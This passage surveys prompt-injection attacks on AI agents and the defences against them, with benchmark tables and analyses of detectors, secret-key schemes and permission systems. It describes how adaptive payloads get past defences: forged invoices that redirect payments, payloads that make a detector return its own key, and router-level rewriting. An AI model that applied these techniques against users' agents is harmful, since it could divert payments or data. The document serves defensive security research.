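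Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge in the study, but successes against some models were very rare. For the Protect AI detector, the published success rate against GPT-5 is 0.0% both with and without the defence, or fewer than one success in 2,000 submissions.

Some defences seemed to make attacks more successful. With Spotlighting on, the share of successful submissions rose for four of the six models, including from 28.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Grok 4, it fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. The increases may have occurred because contestants reused payloads they had perfected on the undefended version.

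### AutoDojo's six rounds

Defending against an attacker with 800 attempts, a copy of the agent and a transcript of each run is a demanding standard. AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues released in 2026, uses a much weaker attacker, which doesn't know which defence is running or what the user has asked for, and learns only how many user requests a payload succeeded under.

The attacker knows the document that will carry the payload, such as a bill or a hotel review. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, starts from payloads made with existing attacks and keeps a ranking of everything tried. In each round, it reads the five best entries, works out why they succeeded or failed, guesses what kind of defence might be active and writes one new payload. The benchmark tests that payload under every request that leads an agent to the same document and adds the number of successes to the ranking. After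 six rounds, the result is the best new payload.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and five models on three of AgentDojo's four suites. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder not to obey outside content | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
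| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

Where AutoDojo scored below the fixed attack, the higher figure is again the one to go by.

PIGuard's failure against an adapted attack is the clearest result. PIGuard splits a tool's output into sentences, scores each one and deletes those that look like injections. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file that the attacker can write to. PIGuard deletes nearly all of the fixed attack, which is a message addressed to the AI. AutoDojo's version, which the attacker can write without seeing the session, is an invoice with a tiny verification fee and a notice that the payee's account has changed.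 None of its sentences is a command, so PIGuard deletes nothing and the agent pays the attacker.

The last four defences in the table restrict what the agent may do instead of looking for suspicious text, and none of them let through more than 8.2% of either attack. Progent and DRIFT each rely on a helper model, and to save money the team optimised its payloads against a cheaper helper than the one in the final test, so an attacker who practised on the real configuration might do better. Some of the same researchers also designed ROPE, so they had an interest in its result.

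Newer models resist AutoDojo far better on their own. With no defence, it succeeded 8.7% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. When PIGuard defended DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest model tested, the fixed attack never succeeded, but AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also cut the share of tasks that model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

The defences reduced task completion more on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these with no defence, 6.7% with Progent and 1.7% with Protect AI, although Progent had reduced completion only mildly on AgentDojo. With ROPE, which did best, the model completed 43.3% of the tasks and AutoDojo succeeded 2.9% of the time.

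### Requests that leave more to the agent

Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo, like the fixed attack, generally succeeded more often when the user's request was more open-ended. The table gives AutoDojo's success rates against GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Request spells everything out | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
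| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an injected item only has to look like another item on the list. The last column is based on 24 cases built from four user requests, so its exact values are imprecise. AgentDyn has 12 such requests, and the pattern held in two of its three suites. In the third, which covers everyday errands, undefended GPT-4o-mini was about equally vulnerable to all three kinds.

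These figures suggest how much an attacker could gain from reading the session, even without writing a better payload. AutoDojo's attacker can't choose which requests to attack, and succeeds against PIGuard 28.0% of the time. An attacker who could read the request, and attacked only when the user had left the action open, would succeed 54.2% of the time with the same payloads. But they would skip most sessions and succeed about 13 times instead of 109, so being selective makes sense only if a failed attempt risks exposure. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, choosing sessions this way would raise the success rate by a few percentage points at most.

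### More feedback, mixed results

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues varied the information given to the attacker, using GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard. In one version, the attacking model was also given the reasons each payload had failed, including PIGuard's internal scores. Its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. When told that PIGuard was catching its payloads, the model rewrote them to be less conspicuous, and they became less persuasive to the agent.

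In another version, the attacker learned the result for each request separately and could fit a payload to each one. This version is the closest AutoDojo comes to an attacker who knows the user's task. It raised success from 8.6% to 15.7% in the travel suite, where blind payloads did worst. More rounds also helped modestly, with overall success rising from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

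The fall to 23.4% may not hold for other attackers. Nasr and colleagues also gave their search the detector's scores, and it broke PIGuard in 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the agent's model. The two teams used different agents, budgets and scoring rules, so their results can't show which of the search's advantages mattered most.

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker between these two. The attacker doesn't know the user's request but sees the agent's visible actions after each attempt, and a program labels the attempt as successful, partly successful, detected or ignored. Against an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this attacker succeeded 47.8% of the time on AgentDojo, compared with 32.9% for fixed payloads. With defences, success rose only from 12.7% to 14.9% when the agent repeated the user's request, and stayed at 0.4% when the agent removed tools that the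 request didn't need. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote the payloads, which may explain some of the contrast with Nasr and colleagues' results.

### Learning from refusals

Repeated attempts can succeed by luck or because the attacker learns from failures. Jain, Hartmann and Li separated these two causes in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026). Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another leak a secret, approve something it shouldn't or break some other rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, while the defender starts afresh each round. The defender runs no tools and produces only text, which a program checks.

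They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, for a total of 945 matches. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of matches, depending on the defender. By the fifteenth, they had succeeded in 7.9% of matches against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the totals were still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with the ICML conference gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.)

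A smaller experiment on three scenarios held the number of attempts at 15. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 matches, while those who couldn't succeeded in none. That gap is too large to be luck, so the attackers were learning, at least in these scenarios.

The defender's memory had the opposite effect. When the defender kept the earlier rounds in its context, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%, in 54 matches of each kind. This matters for a hostile tool or co-resident agent that tries several times in one session. It can learn from each refusal, but its failed attempts stay in the context and may make the model more likely to resist later ones. An attacker who can open a new session for every attempt avoids this, as does a router that deletes the failed attempts from the context.

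A simple instruction helped against some attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's prompt that told it to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. The attack success rate across six scenarios fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In a scenario about reviewing papers, where attackers forged changes to reviewers' scores, successful attacks fell from 13 in 45 matches to none. In a scenario about protecting a password, they stayed at 18 in 45. The attackers wrote new payloads against the amended prompt, so this is better evidence than a test with old payloads.

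Successful payloads did not work reliably when reused, even against the same model. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful matches, the inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model and 11.8% on a different model.

### Where automated attacks stall

Hofer and colleagues found similar limits on AgentDojo. They adapted TAP, in which a language model writes payloads, branches out from the promising ones and drops the rest, and compared it with GCG. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, TAP's best version succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time, although four independent runs of its better version together broke 30% of the test cases. Payloads that GCG had tuned on Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

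The attacking model often limited the attack's success. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the writer of general-purpose payloads, the success rate against Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. Some attacking models refused the task, and others wrote payloads that warned the target it was reading a prompt injection. A criminal can avoid these problems by using a model without safety training, as Nasr and colleagues did for their reinforcement learning. A low success rate for an automated attack can therefore be due to the attacking model as much as the defence.

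They compared two versions of TAP that differed in what the attacker knew about the session. In one, the attacker knew the exact user task and the state of the environment. In the other, it wrote one text for many tasks after practising on a sample of them. Against Qwen3-4B, the informed attacker succeeded 44.6% of the time and the general one 45.2%. Against GPT-5, the figures were 4.5% and 4.7%, and the general attacker succeeded in about twice as many different cases.

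The general attacker knew less about the task than the informed attacker but had more practice. It tested every candidate on 18 practice cases, while the informed attacker had feedback from only one, so the comparison doesn't show that knowing the task is worthless. An informed attacker could also reuse the general text. That text also depended on knowing roughly what the agent was for. Against GPT-5, it never worked in the travel suite, which the attacker had not practised on.

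The payloads that beat GPT-5 suggest that an attacker could also read the session to learn what text would look natural at a given point. Commands that claimed authority worked on Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5 usually ignored them or asked the user for more details. The payloads that worked on GPT-5 looked like normal content for the document, such as payment details in a bill, or presented the harmful step as something the user's task required.

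### Developers' own results

Developers run prompt-injection tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model had the best result yet on an external benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. The card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, again lists prompt injection among the safety tests for agents, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, describes resistance to indirect injection as improved.

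These statements compare one model with another, which is good evidence of progress. But readers can't tell from a ranking alone what the attackers could see, how many attempts they had or whether they knew the defences. Those conditions can decide the result. GPT-5 Mini, for example, scored 0% or 75% depending on the attack.

### From a blind attacker to one who reads the session

An attacker who reads the session can always send the best payload available to a blind attacker, who cannot read it. A defence that fails against a blind attacker will therefore also fail against one who reads the session, and needs no separate test, provided that both attackers can write in the same place and have had the same chance to practise.

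*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the access an attacker has while building a payload from the access they have when using it. In the tests above, attackers could run the defended agent repeatedly before the attempt that counted. An attacker inside a live session may get only one or two attempts, so they would have to practise on a copy of the agent beforehand. An attacker who controls a router can see enough of the agent's setup to make a good copy. One who controls a weather tool sees much less and may practise on the wrong model, and payloads built against one model often fail against another.

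*AdapTools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a matching distinction between two attackers, based on what each can see at the moment of attack. One runs a tool server and may see part of the session, such as the last tool the agent called. The other only publishes hostile text. But the model that writes their payloads receives the user's task while it builds up its strategies, so it starts with more information than either attacker would normally have.

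A defence that stops an attacker who doesn't know the agent's task may still fail against one who does. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Progent held AutoDojo's success rate to 7.7%, but it did little better than no defence against three of AgentPI's five kinds of attack tailored to the task.

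## Analysis of defences that depend on a secret

An attacker who can practise on a copy of an agent will probably learn how its defence works. Cryptographers have long assumed this of their opponents. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and random, so after a leak its owner can replace it more quickly and easily than a whole design.

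The designers of several defences against prompt injection publish the method but keep a key secret, such as a random string. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, provided that the attacker can't read or use the key. But many of these defences put the key in text that a language model reads alongside the attacker's words.

### Where the key lies

The secret can be in the agent's own context, in a separate call to a model, or in ordinary code that no model reads. The main kinds of defence work as follows:

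- **Random delimiters:** software puts markers around untrusted text, so that an attacker can't write a convincing end marker. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) draws them at random from a list. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, create a new pair for every request.
- **Hidden test words:** software plants a random word in the prompt and searches the model's output for it. If the word turns up, part of the prompt has leaked. Dorzhiev and Liu's markers double as test words.
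- **Known-answer detection:** a separate model has to repeat a random key and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If it fails, the text probably contains instructions. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trained a model for this job.
- **A hidden second run:** Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, run the model again with a dummy task in place of the user's request, and compare the tool calls.
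- **Authentication tags:** Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, have the model label its answers with tags that change with every query. Code then keeps only the answer with the right tag.
- **Encrypted permissions:** Chan (2025), in *Encrypted Prompt*, attaches a list of permissions to each request, and code on the server checks it before running any action.

| Defence | Where the secret lies | What does the checking | Can a tool see it? | Can a co-resident agent see it? | Can a router see it? |
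|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random delimiters | Agent's context | The model | If the model repeats it | If it shares the context or the model repeats it | Yes |
| Hidden test word | Agent's context | Code | If the model repeats it | If it shares the context or the model repeats it | Yes |
| DataSentinel | Separate model call | Code, from the model's answer | No | Normally no | If that call passes through it |
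| MELON | Separate model call | Code, from the model's tool calls | No | Normally no | If that call passes through it |
| FATH | Agent's context | The model, then code | If the model repeats it | If it shares the context or the model repeats it | Yes |
| Encrypted Prompt | Server code | Code | No | No | No |

An attacker can get a model to reveal the secret that a defence depends on. Dorzhiev and Liu tested a payload that asked Llama 3.3 70B for its boundary markers, and the model output them in all 60 runs. They suggest filtering the model's replies for anything that looks like a marker.

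### A 64-bit tag

Suppose an agent's software puts a random 64-bit tag on every genuine instruction from the user, and the agent ignores instructions without the tag. A blind guess has a 1 in 2^64 chance of success, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. An attacker who made a million guesses a second for a year would have less than a two-in-a-million chance of finding the tag.

An attacker who has read a reusable tag can copy it and succeed every time. A longer tag wouldn't help, because 128 bits are as easy to copy as 64.

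If each tag is valid for only one instruction, an attacker who has read an old tag has to guess the next one. But a router handles each tag before the model receives it, so it can replace the user's instruction with its own and keep the tag.

If the model copies the current tag into a tool call, a hostile tool can put that tag in its reply. The software can prevent this by creating the next round's tag only after the reply arrives, when the attacker's text is already fixed. This doesn't stop a router either, since a router can rewrite the finished prompt.

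Stopping the router requires a check outside the model that ties the tag to one exact action. When a user approves the payment of an electricity bill, a small approval program could compute

t = MAC(K; payee, amount, serial number),

where K is a key that the program shares with the bank, and MAC is a message authentication code, a function that nobody can compute without the key. The bank repeats the calculation before it pays and refuses any serial number it has already seen. K never enters a prompt. A router can read t, but t is valid only for that payee and amount. To redirect the money, the router would have to guess a new tag.

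| Design | Blind attacker | Attacker who has read an earlier tag | Router carrying the current message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reusable tag | 2^-64 | 1 | 1 |
| New tag for each instruction, created late | 2^-64 | 2^-64 | 1 |
| Tag for one exact action, checked in code | 2^-64 | 2^-64 | 2^-64 |

These are the chances of passing the check on one attempt, if the check is exact. A language model doesn't compare strings as reliably as a program does. If it obeys an untagged instruction with probability q, the blind attacker's chance in the first two designs is

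2^-64 + (1 − 2^-64) q,

which is practically equal to q. A longer tag reduces only the first term.

### Markers that the model reads loosely

The same reasoning applies to random delimiters. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* considers an attacker who knows the whole list of marker pairs and guesses which one is in use. The attack succeeds if the guess is correct, and occasionally even if it is wrong. The list has 84 pairs, so the attacker guesses correctly about 1.2% of the time. A longer list would make correct guesses rarer, but it would not prevent the attacks that succeed despite a wrong guess.

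Dorzhiev and Liu's markers are practically impossible to guess, because each contains 96 bits from a hash of the time, the session and a random number. One payload, written with altered spelling and an urgent tone, still succeeded in 38 of 100 runs on Llama 3.3 70B. No marker leaked in any of those runs.

The same payload succeeded 88 times with markers from the fixed list. Dorzhiev and Liu present the fall from 88 to 38 as a benefit of the new method, but secrecy probably contributed little to it. The payload was a fixed text that did not use the markers, and no markers had leaked from the old version either. The new markers also look different and may have been clearer to the model. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a gap that could be due to chance. Single use mainly helps by making a leaked marker worthless, but none of the payloads tried to reuse one.

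*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models treat inexact boundary marks as real ones. It tested payloads that imitated the punctuation between fields of data, for example by using a curly quotation mark in place of a straight one. An ordinary program would not accept these imitations as boundaries, but attacks using them still succeeded 35.8% to 43.3% of the time on JSON, a common data format, and 20.0% to 53.3% of the time on web pages. These rates may not apply to random strings, which may be harder to imitate than familiar punctuation.

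Dorzhiev and Liu warn that an insider who can read the logs could recompute a marker from its inputs, and they recommend adding a secret key to the calculation. The key would stop someone who has only the inputs, but not an attacker who reads the context, because that attacker sees the finished marker and doesn't need to compute it.

Code searches for a hidden test word, so the check doesn't depend on a loose reading of the text. But an attacker who knows the word can tell the model to leave it out or disguise it. An attacker who controls a router already has the prompt, and so doesn't need the model to leak anything.

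### A detector that gives away its key

In known-answer detection, the software picks a random key k and gives a detector model g an instruction d(k) to repeat it, followed by the untrusted text x. The text counts as contaminated if

k does not appear in g(d(k), x).

DataSentinel uses a seven-character key and deliberately trains its detector to follow planted instructions readily. When the input contains such an instruction, the detector should then be more likely to follow it and fail to repeat the key. Training alternates between searching for payloads that get past the detector while still misleading the model doing the user's task, and retraining the detector on those payloads. In the original tests, the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks.

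Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything except the key, and compared this to the usual assumption in cryptography. Unlike a cipher program, however, this detector can follow instructions in the message it is processing.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits that difference. The detector's prompt contains both the key and the attacker's text, so the attacker can write a payload that tells a model to return the key if it has been given one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The attacker never sees the key and doesn't have to guess it.

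They split the detector's misses into two parts:

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ε₁ is the chance that the detector ignores the payload and repeats the key as instructed, and ε₂ is the chance that it follows a payload that makes it return the key. Training the detector to follow planted instructions lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂.

In a test with 500 different keys, the trained detector followed the payload's instruction to return the key 94.8% of the time. In full attacks, it caught 1.3% to 12.7% of payloads for six of the seven attacker tasks, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarising, which DataSentinel had used in training. The whole attack, including the attacker's task, succeeded up to about 88% of the time.

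The untrained version of the detector missed only 4.5% to 11.7% of these payloads, but it also flagged 79% to 100% of clean texts, so it caught the attacks largely by flagging almost everything. This makes the comparison misleading as evidence for Choudhary and colleagues' conclusion that the training made the detector less robust.

In a wider study of adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel in every case they tested. The user asked the model either to judge the sentiment of a text or to detect spam, and the attacker had to make it do the other task. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Their published example doesn't mention a key. It presents the attacker's task as a refinement of the user's, and this wording apparently didn't stop the detector from repeating the key.

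Hiding the wording of the detector's instruction probably wouldn't help. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the instruction to repeat a key has a fixed answer, while the answer to the user's task depends on the data, so an attacker can write a payload that distinguishes the two without knowing the wording. More training would cover only some of the many ways to phrase such a payload. They recommend that the detector stop following planted instructions altogether, but that would make it an ordinary classifier, and adaptive attacks get past those too.

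Reading the session adds little against DataSentinel, since attackers who never see the key already succeed.

### MELON's dummy task

MELON compares what the agent does for the user with what it does when the user's request is missing. At each step:

1. The model proposes its next tool calls in the normal way.
2. MELON gives the same model all the tool results so far, with a neutral task such as summarising them in place of the user's request.
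3. It stores any tool calls from this second run, because a planted instruction may take effect sooner when there is no user task to do first.
4. It compares the proposed calls with the stored ones and stops the agent if any pair is too similar.

A payment should appear in both runs if a planted instruction causes it, but only in the first if it depends on the user's request.

With the defence, four fixed attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded 0.24% of the time on average, compared with 16.06% without it. The defence also reduced task completion with no attack from 80.4% to 68.0%, and its second run roughly doubled the cost of calling the model.

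MELON also raised false alarms on 9.28% of the tasks. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source in every case. But one of the tasks was to pay a bill, which is a reasonable request. MELON can also miss attacks. If a payload only changes the amount of a payment that the user requested, the agent has no reason to make the payment in the second run, so the two runs have no matching payment. That helps explain MELON's poor results against altered details in AgentPI.

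The defence's threat model assumes that attackers can't see the model's input or output. A router can see both, and if the second run uses the same connection, it can see the dummy task as well. The paper's appendix gives the default dummy task in full, so by Kerckhoffs's principle that task is part of the public design and can't serve as the secret key. An operator could instead pick a different task at random for each check. Zhu and colleagues tried four alternative tasks, and the strongest fixed attack still succeeded in less than 1.5% of cases.

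Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search defeated MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, even though the attacker knew nothing about the defence. The search happened to find payloads that caused the harmful call only in the run with the user's request. An attacker who knew the defence fully succeeded 95% of the time, using payloads that cause no harm in the run with the dummy task. Secrecy therefore reduced the attacker's success rate by at most 19 percentage points in this test. The success rate against MELON was low on AgentLure because nobody had adapted the payloads to the defence.

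Choosing the dummy task at random should help against an attacker who has to recognise it. But an attacker who reads the session knows the user's real request, and could write a payload that takes effect only when that request is present. This attacker would not need to know the dummy task. Nobody appears to have tested such a payload, though it follows the same logic as the attack on known-answer detection.

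It would also undermine the proof behind MELON's claim to be "provable". Zhu and colleagues consider a version that runs n dummy tasks and averages the similarity scores. Its chance of missing an attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²),

where μ is the expected similarity under attack and θ is the threshold for an alarm. With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 dummy tasks, the bound is about 0.03% (the paper misprints it as 0.018%). But it holds only if μ is above θ. A payload that takes effect only with the user's real request would lower the similarity for every dummy task at once, so adding more of them wouldn't help. A hundred extra model runs at each step would also be very expensive.

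### Keeping the secret in a separate checker

A defender could reply that these methods fail because a model handles the secret, and that a separate checker would keep the secret safe from someone reading the session. The payment tag shows that this can work, but success depends on what the checker verifies and who decides what to approve.

FATH keeps only part of its secret out of the model's context. For each query, its software creates five tags with a keyed hash. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text, and three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its answers to anyone else. The model sorts its answers under these tags, and code extracts the one meant for the user. The hash key stays in the code, but the tags are in the prompt, where an attacker who can read the full context can see them.

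Wang and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence's design but not the current tags. They used made-up tags and asked the model to put their answer in the authorised section. These attacks never succeeded against GPT-3.5, but succeeded in 26% to 34% of cases against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The defence's code accepts only answers inside the genuine tags, so Llama 3 presumably supplied those tags itself. On InjecAgent, the attacks always failed against both models.

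The secret tags also contributed less to the defence than the instructions about how to use them. Adaptive attacks on the GPT-3.5 version succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the tags and 34% to 56% of the time without the instructions. Even the paper's "worst case" attacker, who had the model's internals and could optimise the payload against sample tags, didn't see the tags of the query under attack. A router could read those tags and put any answer inside them.

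Encrypted Prompt relies on code rather than the model to block unauthorised actions. A program on the user's device sets the permissions for each request, perhaps according to whether the user has recently entered a password. The server checks that nobody has changed them and blocks any action they don't cover. An attacker who reads the context doesn't learn the server's private key and can't widen the permissions by persuading the model. Chan proposes the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

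The proposal doesn't tie a set of permissions to one request. If the same permissions always come with the same public key, a router could copy a broad set from one request and attach it to another. A signature that covered the request and a serial number would prevent this. A more basic limit, which Chan acknowledges, is that an attacker can still misuse any action the permissions allow. If the user has authorised payments, for example, the server won't detect that the payee is wrong.

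*A2AS* (2025) applies the check earlier, by attaching a hash to each prompt and validating it before the model reads the text. This can reveal tampering only if the hash includes a secret key, since anyone who knows the inputs can compute a plain hash. A valid hash also shows only where the text came from and that it hasn't changed, so a hostile tool's own reply could pass. Signed model replies have a similar limit, because a tool call caused by a payload still carries a valid signature.

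The payment tag is stronger because a person approves the exact payee and amount, and the bank checks both. Reading the session doesn't help an attacker forge that approval. But the tag doesn't protect a user who misses the wrong account number on a forged bill, like the one that got past ARGUS, and approves it.

Some checks don't need a secret. If the agent's software calls its tools directly, it can identify which text came from the user and enforce a rule about payments without a key. A key is necessary when the approval must pass through something the attacker can alter, such as a router.

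## Analysis of defences that restrict what the agent may do

Suppose an agent's software blocks payments to any account the user didn't name. An attacker who has read the rule, the request and the whole session can write a payload that changes which account the model proposes. But the payload can't get a payment to an unnamed account approved, because the software compares the proposed account only with the user's request.

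An attacker who can read the agent's context can tailor a payload to it, but a guarantee that holds for every possible payload covers this attacker as well as a blind one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agents, gives the general form of this guarantee: if software labels data as untrusted, changes to that data can't influence any value that passes a check for trust. CaMeL, Progent and ROPE apply this idea at different points.

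### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL comes from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. **Planning.** A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Running.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
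3. **Reading.** When the program needs a fact from a document, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it and returns it as a value.
4. **Labelling.** The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In one example, the program reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address, and sends Bob a note. Someone who writes in the channel can't add a step, because the program already exists, but they can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, and the label check does so only if somebody has written a policy against untrusted recipients.

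CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. One policy requires that whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted data. If a program breaks a policy, the planner receives the offending sequence of steps and can try again.

Planning first is harder for an agent that operates a screen, because the planner doesn't know what will appear. The plan therefore needs branches, and the agent chooses between them based on what the page shows. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) altered pages so that the agent took a harmful branch that was already in its plan. The attack worked in 87.8% of 74 cases against CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for computer-use agents, and in 90.5% against an ordinary agent.

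Before reading anything, their own defence, COBRA, sets which sites, tools and values each branch may use. It then checks outgoing requests against those limits. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in their benchmark and kept 97% of the utility on clean tasks. But it doesn't verify that a branch condition is true or count repeated operations, so an attacker might still cause a permitted payment to be made at the wrong time or repeated.

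### Progent: permission rules that can change

Progent lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the first rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a solver (a program that decides logical formulas) tests whether a new policy P′ satisfies

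A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent applies a change to the agent's rules at once if the change only removes permissions. Any other change needs approval, so the agent can't gain permissions silently, even if a payload manipulates the model that writes the rules.

Suppose the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's to-do email requires. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, so the agent needs more tools. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The solver can identify both changes to the policy as expansions, but it can't determine which one the user would want.

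The guarantee therefore depends on the approver. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that the guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause updates that loosen those policies.

In Progent's main AgentDojo test, with GPT-4o, the software automatically approved every expansion of the policy. Attack success still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. But automatic approval removes the guarantee, so the 1.0% is mainly evidence that the model wrote sensible rules when tested against fixed attacks. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. This took less work than approving every call, because only 6% of updates were expansions.

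### ROPE: where each value came from

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, restrict the values that an agent may put into sensitive parts of a tool call, such as the payee. ROPE recognises three trusted origins:

- the user's request and account identity;
- content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as a verified email sender;
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as a bank's log of past payments.

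Before the task starts, a language model reads only trusted input and chooses a rule for each sensitive parameter. One rule accepts only values from the request, another also accepts values from named sources, and a third accepts any value. As the agent works, software labels everything the agent reads by origin. Before each action that changes something or sends data out, a program checks whether each sensitive parameter's value appears in a source that its rule allows. The whole value must appear there, so evil.com isn't accepted just because a trusted source mentions notevil.com.

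ROPE's Proposition 2 concerns the effect of rewording untrusted text. It compares two runs with the same user request and environment, in which the agent proposes the same value v for parameter p of tool f at step t. If the tool outputs up to that step differ only in text that ROPE doesn't trust, ROPE makes the same decision about v in both runs.

The proof is short. ROPE allows v only if

v ∈ Adm_t(π(f, p)),

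where π(f, p) is the rule for that parameter and Adm_t is the set of values that the rule accepts at step t. The rule comes only from trusted input. For rules about origin, the accepted set comes only from trusted texts. Untrusted text enters neither, so rewording it changes nothing.

The analysis depends on the platform's labels being truthful (A1). Text labelled as coming from a named source must come from that source, and text counted as the user's own record must be the user's. Proposition 1 guarantees that every value accepted under an origin rule appears in an accepted origin. It also requires that protected records contain only values of trusted origin (A2) and that the list of sensitive parameters is complete (A3).

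Proposition 2 assumes that v and the trusted texts are fixed, but an attacker can try to change both. A payload might cause the agent to propose another value, or to open more of the user's records, which adds to the texts that ROPE accepts. Because ROPE never blocks read-only calls, a payload could have the agent open the payment log and choose the wrong payee if the rule accepts past payees. The money would go to someone already in the user's records, not to an account of the attacker's choosing.

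### Redirecting a payment

A user writes: "Pay 120 euros to account NP-4471." The software admits only payees that the user named, so the set of permitted accounts is

P = {NP-4471}.

An attacker with account X-9902 has read the whole session and knows the rule. They plant a notice that gives the right amount and says the company has changed banks. Suppose the notice fools the model every time. The model proposes a payment to X-9902, and the software blocks it because X-9902 isn't in P. No other wording would get the payment through, as long as every payment goes through the check, the check uses the user's real request, and the payment tool pays the account it is given.

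The rule covers only the payee, so the attacker could still try to make the agent pay NP-4471 ten times the amount, or pay it twice, unless other rules limit the amount and number of payments.

Now the user says only "pay the bill". The request contains no account, so P has to come from somewhere else.

| Source of the payee | What must now be trusted | How the attacker could redirect the money |
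|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The request and the check | No way to do it |
| The user's past payments | The bank's records as well | To another past payee |
| A bill from a verified sender the user named | The sender and the platform's verification as well | By taking over the sender's account |
| Any bill the agent finds | Everyone who can write or alter the bill | By putting X-9902 on the bill |

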